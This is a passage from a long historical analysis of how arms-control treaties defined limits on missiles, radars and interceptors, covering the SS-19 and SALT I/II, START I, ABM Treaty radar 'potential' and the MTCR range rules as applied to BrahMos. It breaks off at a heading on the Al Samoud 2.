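Whether the SS-19 looks light or heavy depends on the metric. Its diameter was exactly halfway between those of the SS-11 and the SS-9, and its launch weight was somewhat closer to the SS-11's. But it could deliver about four times the payload of an SS-11, and about as much as some versions of the SS-9, the missile that Article II was supposed to keep out of these silos.

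During the negotiations, the Americans had tried to rule out a missile of this size by proposing a limit of roughly 70 cubic metres for a light missile.

The SS-19 would have been far above that limit. If we treat each missile as a plain cylinder, the SS-11 has a volume of 53 to 60 cubic metres, the SS-9 about 226, and the SS-19 about 118:

π × 1.25² × 24 ≈ 118

A real missile narrows towards the nose, so the true figures are lower. Even if the SS-19 filled only three-quarters of the cylinder, its volume would have been almost 90 cubic metres. The limit Brezhnev and Nixon discussed would also have excluded the SS-19, since it was 25 percent wider than the SS-11 and at least 26 percent longer.

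A limit on volume would still have let payload grow. An SS-11 could deliver roughly 2 percent of its own weight, and an SS-19 about 4 percent. Better engines, lighter structures and smaller guidance equipment can raise this share. At 4 percent, even a 50-ton missile could have carried about 2 tons, twice the payload of an SS-11.

An old silo could hold the SS-19 because the SS-11 had not filled it. The SS-11's engines ignited inside the silo, so the hot gas needed space around the missile to escape. A silo also needs room for equipment and for the supports that protect the missile from shock. Soviet engineers could replace much of the equipment and supports and fit a wider missile with less space around it.

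In a hypothetical shaft 4 metres wide, a missile 2 metres in diameter takes up 25 percent of the cross-section, and one 2.5 metres in diameter takes up 39 percent. The wider missile still leaves most of the shaft empty, so the builders do not have to widen it. Depth was probably the harder problem. To hold a missile 24 metres long after a 15 percent increase in depth, the original silo had to be at least 21 metres deep, which is 2 to 4 metres more than the length of an SS-11.

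The new missile mattered most because it could carry more warheads, an increase that the freeze on launchers did not prevent. An SS-19 was MIRVed and could carry six warheads, while the original SS-11 carried one. By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had about 360 SS-19s, which could have carried 2,160 warheads, or about two for every American missile silo.

### From the first flights to the SCC

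The Soviet Union began flight-testing the SS-19 in April 1973, less than eleven months after the signing. Two issues bore on whether the missile was lawful: its volume, because of the American unilateral statement, and how much the Soviets would have to enlarge the silos.

American intelligence agencies disagreed about the silos. A State Department memorandum, *SALT Verification Panel Meeting September 19 1973* (Weiss, 1973), reports that the CIA expected the SS-19 and another new missile, the SS-17, to need modified silos, and the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, to need a new one. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not fully agree, and the defense secretary was preparing to tell Kissinger that the evidence for the CIA's view was uncertain.

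Kissinger was also interested in the silos as a way to apply a future limit on MIRVs. Satellites could not easily show how many warheads a missile carried, but they might show that the Soviets had rebuilt a silo for one of the new types. He wanted to count every such missile against the limit, even if it carried a single warhead. The memorandum calls the SS-17 and SS-19 the "new smaller ICBMs" and the SS-18 the large one. So sixteen months after Smith's statement, American officials were already grouping the SS-19 with the smaller missiles in their own discussions. They may only have meant that it was smaller than the SS-18, but their usage would not have helped them argue that it was heavy.

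Analysts took longer to establish the missile's volume. Satellites could see little of a missile's shape inside its container or silo, so analysts had to work out its size from flight data and what they knew of its fuel and construction. The American statement had defined a heavy missile by its volume, which the United States could not measure directly. Nearly two years passed between the first flight and a formal complaint.

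Measurement was only one cause of the delay. In Moscow in March 1974, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told Brezhnev that the Soviet Union was developing four new missiles and that this was "not in violation of the agreement". He makes the same point several times in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Brezhnev insisted that the Soviets were only improving old missiles, and Kissinger joked that he would hate to see what a really new one looked like.

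Brezhnev then drew a silo to show that a designer could change what went into it without creating a new missile. Kissinger said the Soviet designers had "used the existing space with great skill". Brezhnev answered that the Americans had put their Minuteman III, a new rocket, "in the same hole" as its predecessor. He had a point, because the United States had also used its right to modernise and fitted three warheads where there had been one. But the Minuteman III was at most about a fifth heavier than the missiles it replaced.

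A few days earlier, the Americans had also given the Soviet ambassador a paper proposing a limit on MIRVed ICBMs. It would have allowed the United States 500 Minuteman IIIs and the Soviet Union either 300 SS-19s, or 180 SS-19s and 64 SS-18s. In effect, one SS-18 counted as almost two SS-19s. The offer would have been odd if the American government believed that an SS-19 in an SS-11 silo broke Article II. Kissinger could have been trying to limit a programme he had no legal means to stop.

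The United States finally raised the SS-19 in the SCC in early 1975, as the Soviet Union was beginning to deploy it. The discussion did not get far. The Americans could show that the missile was much larger than the SS-11, but the Soviets had never agreed that this made it heavy, and the commission had no power to settle the disagreement. An American complaint that winter about tests of the SA-5 air-defence radar went better because the Soviet Union could stop the tests, whereas it was not going to abandon a missile it had spent almost five years developing.

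The two governments moved the question to the SALT II negotiations, where they were already trying to define a heavy missile for the future. According to a later State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Brezhnev proposed launch-weight as the test and objected that the American plan to use throw-weight as well was too complicated. The 1979 definition that came out of these talks classed the SS-19 as a light missile.

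### No violation, and the charge of bad faith

The State Department later concluded that the SS-19's size did not violate the Interim Agreement. This is hard to dispute from the text, because Article II banned only heavy missiles, the two sides had not agreed on a definition of one, and the agreed limit on silo size did not apply to the missile itself. Enlarging the silos by more than the permitted 10 to 15 percent would have been a breach, but the American government did not find that the Soviet Union had done so.

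Critics of SALT in the United States accused the Soviet Union of bad faith instead. Soviet leaders knew why the Americans wanted Article II, and Smith had told them on the day of the signing how the United States would classify a missile of this size. They signed anyway and then deployed one with four times the payload of the missile it replaced. The summit memorandum, which was secret at the time, strengthens the charge. It shows that Brezhnev had agreed in principle with the American view of missile size and had himself suggested making the limit a joint one.

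His statements in 1974 also count against him. He told Kissinger that the Soviet Union had undertaken not to introduce new missile systems and was making only improvements "without any increase in diameter". If he meant the missile's diameter, that was false, because the SS-19 was half a metre wider than the SS-11. He may have meant the silo's diameter. Either way, it was misleading to call the SS-19 an improved version of an old missile, though nobody in the room was deceived.

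But the Soviet delegation had openly refused a definition before the signing. A government that intends to deceive has more to gain by accepting a definition and cheating on it, as Japan did with the tonnage of its cruisers. The Soviet refusal showed the Americans that they could not count on a limit to missile size, and Smith reported this to Kissinger four days before the agreement. Nixon and Kissinger decided to sign without a definition rather than insist on one and delay or lose the agreement.

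The charge of bad faith is therefore fair in the sense that the Soviet Union defeated the purpose of Article II as the Americans understood it. The claim that the Soviets tricked the Americans about the rule is much weaker, because both governments knew in May 1972 that they had no agreement on missile size. The unilateral statement made this less obvious to later readers. A senator who saw only a firm American sentence about volume could easily mistake it for a limit.

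### Was the SS-19 designed to the definition?

The dates do not fit well with the common description of the SS-19 as a missile built to exploit SALT I. The Soviet government ordered its development in August 1970, more than a year and a half before the summit. The delegations agreed on the silo wording only in the last week of the negotiations, and on the figure of 10 to 15 percent on the final day. By then the designers must have settled the missile's diameter and approximate weight, since it flew the following April.

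Soviet designers also had a reason unrelated to any treaty to fit the SS-19 into existing silos. The Soviet Union had already paid for about 1,000 SS-11 silos, with their roads, cables and command posts, and rebuilding one cost less than digging a new one elsewhere. American designers also fitted the Minuteman III into existing silos.

The SS-19 was therefore not designed to a treaty limit in the way that Mogami was. Mogami's designers chose guns of exactly 155 millimetres because a treaty had already set the boundary there. The only volume threshold anyone had proposed for the SS-19 was the American figure of roughly 70 cubic metres, and the missile was not close to it.

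It is more plausible that Soviet negotiators shaped the definition to fit the missile. They rejected a volume limit that would have excluded the SS-19 and accepted a silo limit that it could meet. Their behaviour on 24 and 25 May also fits this explanation. They proposed a ban on any increase in silo size, then withdrew it within a day, just as Kissinger accepted it. If the SS-19 needed slightly larger silos, as the CIA later believed, the ban would have blocked it, and someone in Moscow may have realised this overnight.

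That is an inference, and the Soviets may simply have wanted to stop renegotiating a settled text. Gromyko told Kissinger that Soviet experts saw little difference between the versions, and Smirnov kept asking for the wording that the two delegations in Helsinki had already approved.

The missile came before the agreement, but the agreement could still have influenced the work on the silos. Soviet engineers did most of the rebuilding after 1972, when they knew the limit of 10 to 15 percent, and they may have adjusted the silos' width or depth to stay within it.

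## Redrawing the line around a missile already built

SALT I had left the word "heavy" undefined, and by the time the SALT II negotiators tried to define it, the Soviet Union was already deploying the SS-19. After years of dispute, the negotiators made the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile. The American working paper *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still lists the definition of a heavy ICBM among the unresolved issues that November.

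### The heaviest light missile

Article II of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, defines a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed on 18 June 1979. On its own this definition is circular, because a reader has to know which missiles are light before finding the heaviest of them. The two sides solved the problem in an attached list of missile types, which describes the SS-19 as "the heaviest in terms of launch-weight and throw-weight of light ICBMs".

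A missile counted as heavy if it exceeded the SS-19 in either launch-weight or throw-weight. Brezhnev had wanted to use launch-weight alone, which would have let payloads keep growing. Throw-weight alone would have let a country build a very large missile, test it with a small payload and load more onto it later.

The negotiators also applied the upper limit for light ICBMs, set by the weights of the Soviet SS-19, to other weapons. Neither side could deploy a ballistic missile on a submarine or an aircraft if it exceeded the SS-19 in either weight. The negotiators capped heavy ICBMs at the weights of the Soviet SS-18, the largest ICBM in service.

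The treaty repeated the old ban on converting launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones. Under the new definition, an SS-19 in an SS-11 silo was clearly lawful.

But the text gave no weight in kilograms for either missile, and the two governments agreed to exchange data on the number of their weapons, not their weight. The Americans had to estimate the limit from intelligence, while the Soviets could look it up.

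### Limits on silos and new types

The SALT II negotiators also changed the limit on enlarging silos. The 1972 limit had allowed an increase of 10 to 15 percent in "dimensions". The new one allowed an increase of 32 percent in internal volume, whether the builder widened the silo, deepened it or did both. Widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by about 32 percent, so the negotiators probably derived the new limit from the old one. A builder who kept the width the same could now add 32 percent to the depth, but could no longer argue for adding 15 percent to both.

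They measured the increase from the silo's size on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later. Any enlargement the Soviets had already made for the SS-19 therefore counted. If the allowance had started again in 1979, a silo that had already grown by 32 percent could have ended up 74 percent larger than in 1972:

1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 1.74

The Carter administration also wanted to ban all new types of ICBM. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, a press article in the CIA's files, the Soviets refused, and the two sides settled on one new type each. That let the United States go ahead with the MX, a planned successor to the Minuteman III. The new type had to be a light missile with no more than ten warheads.

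To apply this limit, the negotiators had to distinguish a new missile from an improved old one. They counted a missile as a new type if it differed from those flight-tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages or in the kind of propellant, solid or liquid, in any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent.

An improved SS-19, for example, could be up to 1.2 metres longer and 12.5 centimetres wider. Using both allowances would add about 16 percent to the missile's volume (1.05³ ≈ 1.16), but its launch-weight could still rise by only 5 percent. The fixed date also prevented a country from adding 5 percent to a missile and then another 5 percent to the result.

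Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reports that the Americans wanted the 5 percent rule to cover both increases and decreases, while the Soviets seemed willing to accept it only for increases. The final text covers both, with an exception for a missile that is lighter because it carries fewer warheads or decoys, along with less fuel.

The country also could not change the size or weights of its one permitted new type by more than 5 percent after the missile's twenty-fifth test launch, or after its last launch before deployment if that came first. Otherwise the country could have developed several different missiles and called them all the same type.

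### The MX and the American figures

At a secret hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in September 1979, published that November, Senator John Glenn complained that the United States was repeating its mistake of 1972 (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, published by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (1979)). The United States had given the Soviets figures of 90,000 kilograms for launch-weight and 3,600 kilograms for throw-weight, and they had not replied.

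Raymond McCrory of the CIA corrected him. The United States had said it would use these figures for its own new light ICBM, not that they were the SS-19's weights. Glenn replied that the two sides had agreed to make the SS-19 the limit for a new missile, so the American figures were in effect an interpretation of that limit.

Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the SCC, told the senators that "Silence does not mean agreement". The Soviets had said nothing, so they remained free to object later. But he thought this kind of statement could be useful. Unlike the 1972 American statement on heavy missiles, it described what the Americans themselves would build, and they could answer a later complaint by pointing out that they had given notice.

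This distinction is reasonable, since a government does not need anyone's consent to describe its own plans. But giving notice would not have made the MX lawful if it had turned out heavier than the SS-19.

*MX Missile*, an appendix to a 1981 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a missile 70 feet long and 92 inches in diameter, weighing about 192,000 pounds (87,000 kilograms). The finished missile weighed slightly more. It was designed to carry ten warheads, the most the treaty allowed, compared with three on the Minuteman III.

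The table compares the new missiles with the limits. The throw-weights of the three missiles are those the two governments listed in START I.

| | Launch-weight (metric tons) | Throw-weight (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|
| American figures of 1979 | 90 | 3,600 |
| MX | about 88 | 3,950 |
| SS-24, the Soviet new type | about 104.5 | 4,050 |
| SS-19 | about 105 | 4,350 |

The MX came within about 2 percent of the American launch-weight figure and exceeded the throw-weight figure by about 10 percent. START I had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, which may explain some of the excess. The missile was still within the SALT II limit, because the SS-19 was larger by both measures.

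The Americans could have built a bigger missile, because the SS-19 was about 17 percent heavier than their launch-weight figure and had about 21 percent more throw-weight than they had allowed themselves. They had either underestimated the SS-19 or left a wide margin. Soviet designers knew the SS-19's launch-weight and brought the SS-24 to within about 1 percent of it.

The MX would probably have exceeded the limit of roughly 70 cubic metres that American negotiators proposed for a light missile in SALT I. A cylinder of its length and diameter holds about 91 cubic metres, and the MX was nearly as wide as that cylinder for most of its length.

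The Federation of American Scientists, a group that supported arms control, said in 1979 that no major weapon had been "so tangibly encouraged by a SALT treaty" as the MX missile. It added that many people expected Congress to approve the MX even without the treaty.

The treaty probably had more influence on the missile's size. The Pentagon had also considered an 83-inch missile that the Navy could share, but Carter approved the 92-inch version shortly before he signed SALT II. A larger missile could carry more warheads, and it may have reassured senators who thought the treaty favoured the Soviet Union. At the hearing, Graybeal warned that precise numerical limits could lead the other side to design around them, and American designers were lawfully doing much the same with the MX.

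### The SS-25 and an old missile's payload

The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as its one new type. In early 1983 it began testing the SS-25, a smaller missile with a single warhead that a truck could carry. Moscow called the SS-25 a modernisation of the SS-13, a solid-fuel missile from the 1960s. That classification would have made it lawful under the 5 percent rule. The Reagan administration called it a forbidden second new type.

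American officials had watched more than twenty flight tests of the SS-25 by the time Gertz (1986) described a secret government report on them in the *Washington Times*. The report called it "a completely different missile" and put its throw-weight 50 percent above the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference.

To make that comparison, analysts needed a reliable figure for the SS-13. The Soviet Union had developed it long before the 5 percent rule existed and had deployed only about sixty. American analysts had to rely largely on old flight data and could not get better data unless the Soviets flew the missile again. A designer who wanted to pass off a new missile as an old one therefore had good reason to choose an old one the other side had measured poorly.

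Even so, the American estimate would have had to be very wrong for the Soviet claim to be right. Suppose it was 600 kilograms for the SS-13, which would make the SS-25's throw-weight 900. For 900 to be no more than 5 percent above the SS-13's true figure, that figure had to be at least 857:

900 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 857

The estimate of 600 would then have been 30 percent too low. Such an error is possible for an old missile, but it would be large.

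Analysts also had to decide which parts to count toward a missile's throw-weight. SALT II included the warhead, decoys and certain devices for aiming the warhead. Moving steering equipment from the last rocket stage into a separate aiming device could therefore raise the throw-weight without increasing explosive power.

Soviet secrecy also made the SS-25 harder to measure. In the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the Soviets encrypted almost all of their missile telemetry. The treaty prohibited encryption that impeded verification, but the Americans could not easily prove that a particular signal was necessary for verification without revealing how they used it.

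The evidence at the time left room for disagreement. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the definition of a new type imprecise and reported that some analysts thought the missile might fit through a loophole. FAS thought American officials could prove few, if any, of their charges of Soviet violations. But in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25 and called it an "unquestionable violation" of their assurances.

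The data in START I later strongly supported Weinberger's side. They list a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, or 67 percent more. Commonly published launch-weights also differ by more than 5 percent, with the SS-25 lighter at about 45 metric tons, compared with about 51 for the SS-13. On these figures, the SS-25 was a new type by two of SALT II's tests.

The SS-25 was therefore a different case from the SS-19, which had broken no agreed rule. SALT II had a numerical rule for new types, and Soviet officials knew what their own missiles weighed. If the START I figures are right, their claim was false. In a February 1984 speech on Soviet violations, Senator James McClure recalled how Japan and Italy had broken the naval treaties (*Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, Congressional Record, 1984). The comparison fits the SS-25 fairly well, although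 the Soviets tested and deployed the missile openly and the main uncertainty was about the missile it supposedly resembled.

The Senate had never approved SALT II, so the Reagan administration described the SS-25 as a breach of a political commitment. FAS thought little was at stake, because the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 and the Soviets had gained at most a few years' start on a second missile. But in his directive, Reagan cited the pattern of Soviet violations as the main reason he stopped observing the SALT limits, and he included the second new missile type among the violations of SALT II's central provisions. The United States exceeded one of those limits on 28 November 1986, when it deployed its 131st bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

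### Numbers and inspections in START I

The START I negotiators defined a heavy ICBM as one with a launch-weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms.

These figures match the SS-19. Its listed throw-weight was exactly 4,350 kilograms, and its launch-weight, about 105 metric tons, was just under the limit. The line had barely moved since 1979, but both sides could now read it in the treaty.

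They also changed the definition of a new type. Under both treaties, any change in the number of stages or the kind of propellant made a missile a new type, but the treaties treated other changes differently.

| Characteristic | SALT II | START I |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-weight | More than 5 percent | 10 percent or more |
| Length | More than 5 percent | 10 percent or more, for the first stage or the missile without its front section |
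| Diameter | More than 5 percent | 5 percent or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 percent | An increase of 21 percent or more, together with a change of at least 5 percent in first-stage length |

START I was looser partly because it used the definition for a different purpose. SALT II allowed only one new type, so a country gained by calling a new missile old. START I allowed more new light types and assigned each type a number of warheads that counted toward the national total. A country might therefore gain by slightly changing an old missile, calling it new and declaring fewer warheads for it. Higher thresholds made that harder. The extra condition on throw-weight also meant that whether a missile was new could no longer depend on a dispute about payload alone.

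The two governments exchanged technical data for each type and displayed examples so the other side's inspectors could measure length and diameter directly. To check throw-weight, they exchanged telemetry recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The treaty listed the SS-13 and SS-25 as separate types, so the two sides did not have to settle the old argument before applying the new rules.

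### Who gained from the line?

Critics could fairly say that SALT II rewarded the Soviet Union for building first. The Americans had tried to rule out the missile in 1972, but they agreed to classify it as light because the Soviet Union had deployed it. At the 1979 hearing, Senator Charles Percy said the United States had accepted the Soviet definition.

The United States could eventually catch up in light missiles, since the same line allowed it to build the MX, which had more than three times the throw-weight of the Minuteman III. But it deployed its first MX missiles in 1986, eleven years after the first SS-19s, and stopped at fifty, about a seventh of the Soviet SS-19 force.

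The Soviet advantage in heavy missiles was harder to overcome. SALT II barred both sides from adding heavy launchers, which left the Soviet Union with 308 launchers for SS-18s and the United States with no right to build a matching force. Each SS-18 could carry ten warheads, for a total of 3,080. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, Rowny blames the Soviet monopoly on heavy missiles for much of a three-to-one Soviet lead in ICBM warheads. He acknowledges that the American choice to put few warheads on their own missiles also contributed.

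Defenders of the treaty could reply that the Soviets would not have accepted any other line. They had refused a lower line in 1972, when it would only have stopped a missile still in development. By 1979 that line would have required them to remove hundreds of deployed missiles or count them as heavy. The silo rule did use a 1972 baseline, but only because the Soviets could accept it without undoing work they had already done.

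In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed stricter limits, including a cut in Soviet heavy missiles to 150. The Soviets rejected the package as inconsistent with an earlier understanding between Brezhnev and President Ford, according to the treaty history on the Aerospace Corporation website. Fourteen years later, in START I, they accepted a limit of 154. Cuts to deployed missiles were therefore negotiable, but political conditions in 1991 were very different, and the United States had by then built its own new missiles.

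The reply is persuasive for 1979. If the Americans had refused the SS-19 as the upper limit, they would probably have had no agreed limit at all. The limit they accepted did restrain later designs. Neither country deployed a new type of ICBM heavier than the SS-19 before START I defined the limit in numbers instead of by comparison. But countries still had an incentive to build before the next negotiation, and the Soviet Union benefited from doing so again with the SS-25, which entered START I as an ordinary permitted type.

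## Limits on range, payload and radar power

A missile's range changes with its payload weight and fuel load, so an inspector cannot measure it directly the way he can measure length and diameter, which stay the same however the missile is used. SALT II's negotiators faced the same problem with throw-weight, which the Americans had to estimate from Soviet test flights. The same hardware can fall on either side of a performance limit, depending on how its owner loads, operates or tests it.

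### Radar power in the ABM Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972, on the same day as the Interim Agreement. The treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range ballistic missiles. Each side could defend two small areas (one after 1974), with at most 100 interceptors in each.

Large radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, so a country that already had enough of them could add interceptors fairly quickly, before the other side had time to respond. But both countries also needed large radars to warn of an attack and to track satellites, so they could not ban such radars altogether.

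They settled on a limit for phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) define a radar's "potential" as a product of two numbers, a form that American export rules for chips also use:

potential = mean emitted power (watts) × antenna area (square metres)

With some exceptions, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential (mean emitted power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres) above three million. The agreed statements give the same figure for the smaller of the two large radars allowed at a defended missile field, which in practice was an American radar already under construction in North Dakota. A 1979 State Department paper mistakenly gave the antenna area in square miles, which would have made the limit about 2.6 million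 times looser.

A radar's potential is a reasonable measure of how well it can search the sky. An echo weakens with the fourth power of the target's distance, because the signal spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. For radars that search the same area of sky in the same time, range therefore grows with the fourth root of potential, so doubling the range takes sixteen times the potential.

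A radar that emits 30 kilowatts on average through an antenna of 100 square metres is exactly at the limit. So is one that emits 300 kilowatts through 10 square metres:

30,000 × 100 = 300,000 × 10 = 3,000,000

These two radars should search about equally well, but the one with the larger antenna should be better at tracking a missile once it has been found. A larger antenna focuses the beam more tightly and catches more of the echo, so at the same wavelength the tracking signal is proportional to power times the square of the antenna's area. The radar with the larger antenna gets ten times the signal and can track the same object about 1.8 times as far away. A designer who wanted the best tracking radar under the limit would therefore choose a large antenna and low power.

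Satellite photographs could show the antenna but not the radar's average power, which depends partly on how the operators run the transmitter. A transmitter that emits 300 kilowatts for a tenth of the time averages 30 kilowatts. If the operators ran it for a fifth of the time, and the power supply and cooling could cope, the potential of the 100-square-metre radar would rise to six million. The other side could estimate the power from recorded signals, but only for the periods when it was listening.

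Some exceptions depended on a radar's purpose. Radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance could exceed the limit of three million anywhere, while new early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a very large radar far inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and said it was for tracking objects in space. It closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars. The treaty gave no test for telling the two kinds apart, and a limit on power could not settle a dispute about the radar's purpose. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it, and later acknowledged that it broke the treaty.

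### The SA-5 and testing "in an ABM mode"

The negotiators also worried that a country might improve its defences against aircraft until they could stop missiles. Article VI of the ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving air-defence equipment the ability to counter strategic missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define.

In April 1972 the American delegation said it would consider a radar tested in an ABM mode if, for example, the radar took measurements of a target that flew like a strategic missile re-entering the atmosphere. The delegation exempted radars used for purposes such as "range safety or instrumentation", which means keeping a test area safe and recording what happens there. The statement was unilateral, like the American statement on heavy missiles the following month.

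In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that a radar of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile system, was tracking strategic missiles as they came down at a test range. Soviet engineers may only have wanted precise records of the flights, which the treaty permitted, or they may have been learning how to use the SA-5 against missiles. According to the State Department's account, published by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, a real missile defence would have required much more testing and visible changes to other parts of the system, and those changes had not occurred.

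When the Americans raised the matter in the SCC, the Soviets answered that they had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode. They added that the treaty did not limit the use of non-ABM radars for range safety or instrumentation, the exemption the Americans themselves had offered in 1972. The Soviets soon stopped using the radar this way.

Two American witnesses at the 1979 hearing described the Soviet defence differently. Graybeal, the commissioner at the time of the dispute, said the Soviets had mentioned the American statement and that it "may have hurt us". Robert Buchheim, the commissioner in 1979, said the Soviets' arguments had been consistent with the American statements but had not referred to them.

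Either way, the Soviets had a firmer basis for their answer. In May 1972 their delegation had said that the treaty did not limit non-ABM radars used for range safety or instrumentation, and the two sides recorded this exchange as a common understanding. The understanding dealt mainly with the location of test ranges, but the Soviet reply in the SCC used almost the same words as the 1972 statement.

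Graybeal used the phrase "in an ABM mode" as his example when he warned about designing around precise limits. He thought general language left the Americans free to challenge anything that looked suspicious. The SA-5 case partly supports him, since the Americans could complain because the prohibition was vague, and the Soviets answered by citing a specific exemption.

In November 1978 the two governments narrowed the exemption to radars "constructed and used only as instrumentation equipment" (Buchheim, *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim*, 1978). That should have excluded the SA-5 radar, which the Soviets had constructed for air defence. The parties also reused the figure of three million. A phased-array instrumentation radar with a higher potential could stand only at an agreed ABM test range. A less powerful one that measured strategic missiles could also stand where such missiles landed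 in tests.

In an understanding from the Standing Consultative Commission (1985), each side agreed to avoid launching strategic missiles towards an ABM test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment there was operating. The parties made an exception for cases where a hostile or unidentified aircraft suddenly appeared.

American officials also read the definition narrowly. In 1988 the Pentagon approved plans for Zenith Star, an experiment that would have used a laser in orbit to attack rockets but never flew. The Pentagon argued that this was not testing in an ABM mode because the targets would not fly like strategic missiles. For example, they would accelerate downward instead of upward.

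### Interceptor speed and target speed

The ABM Treaty allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, and by the 1990s the United States was developing them. Russia feared that the faster interceptors could also stop its strategic missiles. In September 1997 the two countries, with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed agreements that used speed to distinguish these defences from defences against strategic missiles.

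An interceptor's speed largely determines how much territory it can defend. With 100 seconds to reach an incoming missile, an interceptor averaging 3 kilometres per second can travel at most 300 kilometres, and one averaging 5 can travel 500. The area within reach grows with the square of the distance, so the faster interceptor could protect almost three times as much territory.

The first agreement covered interceptors with speeds up to 3 kilometres per second. The ABM Treaty would not limit them as long as their owner never tested them against a target missile faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The two limits are nearly equivalent, because a warhead released at 5 kilometres per second can travel roughly 3,200 kilometres. An ICBM's warhead needs a speed of about 7 kilometres per second to travel 10,000 kilometres.

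The second agreement applied the same target limits to faster interceptors and banned basing them in space. Each country still had to decide whether its own faster interceptors complied with the treaty, because the agreement did not declare them lawful.

The parties even specified that speed be measured in coordinates fixed to the rotating Earth. This removed a fairly important ambiguity, because the ground at the equator moves at about 0.46 kilometres per second, or 15 percent of the limit of 3 kilometres per second.

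The greater weakness was that the value came from tests. The State Department's *First Agreed Statement of September 26, 1997, Relating to the ABM Treaty* (1997) describes the slower class by its "maximum demonstrated velocities". A country could build an interceptor capable of 4 kilometres per second, fly it with less fuel and demonstrate only 2.9. The interceptor would count as slow, although the country would have to rely in war on a speed it had never tested, which many generals would dislike. Similarly, testing a system only against slow targets would not prove that it was useless against fast ones.

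Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin also said in a joint statement that March, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), that neither side planned such defences with land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. These figures described plans that either government could change, and were not limits.

The 1997 agreements never entered into force. According to the Acronym Institute, each signatory had to ratify or approve them. Russia did so in 2000, but Clinton never sent them to the Senate. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia and three other former Soviet republics formal notice of American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect six months later, ending the treaty that the 1997 agreements were meant to interpret.

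### Trading payload for range

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement among exporting countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that a missile able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres is in Category I, for which members apply a strong presumption of denial. A missile with the range but not the payload is in Category II, and governments decide on each sale separately. The regime does not control the export of complete missiles that meet neither definition.

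A seller can describe the same missile in several ways, because a lighter payload lets it fly farther. If we ignore air resistance and gravity during the burn, two formulas give a rough range for a short-range ballistic missile:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight after the fuel is gone)

range = final speed² ÷ acceleration of gravity

A hypothetical missile has 1,500 kilograms of structure, 2,300 kilograms of fuel and an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second. With an 800-kilogram payload, it weighs 4,600 kilograms at launch and 2,300 kilograms once the fuel is burned. Its final speed is about 1,594 metres per second and its range about 259 kilometres. Cutting the payload to 500 kilograms raises the final speed to about 1,761 metres per second and the range to about 316 kilometres.

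The seller could truthfully advertise an 800-kilogram payload and a range of 259 kilometres, yet the missile belongs in Category I. Under the regime's rules, as printed in South African law, a government reviewing a sale must "take account of the ability to trade off range and payload". The regime also defines range as the greatest distance a fully fuelled missile can fly on its best path, whatever its owner says about normal use.

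These definitions are stricter than a limit on demonstrated performance, but the exporting government applies them itself. It has the design data and often a commercial interest in the result.

### BrahMos at 290 kilometres

India and Russia set up a joint company in 1998 to build BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile based on a Russian anti-ship missile. They advertised its range as 290 kilometres, about 3 percent below the MTCR threshold. Russia was already a member of the regime and India was not.

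The BrahMos warhead weighed only 200 to 300 kilograms, so a range of 300 kilometres or more would probably have put the missile in Category II, where Russia could still have approved its part in the project. Keeping the range below 300 kilometres kept the complete missile out of both categories and avoided the question of Russian approval.

Outsiders had difficulty checking the stated range of the BrahMos missile. It has an air-breathing engine, like a jet aircraft, and can fly much farther at high altitude, where the air is thin, than just above the sea. Its range therefore depends on the flight path as well as fuel and payload, and a test over a shorter distance does not show the maximum.

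India joined the MTCR in June 2016, and in March 2017 it tested a version of BrahMos with a range of more than 400 kilometres. Membership made Russian help easier to justify, though it did not entitle India to it. The quick extension suggests that the MTCR threshold had kept the range at 290 kilometres more than engineering limits had, though sixteen years of development since the first flight would also have improved the missile. India continued to offer a 290-kilometre version abroad, and the Philippines ordered it in 2022.

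If the early BrahMos missiles could fly no farther than 290 kilometres, they were designed to the limit and were lawful. If they could fly farther, Russia was misapplying the regime's definition, but the regime had no inspectorate to check.

### Al Samoud 2

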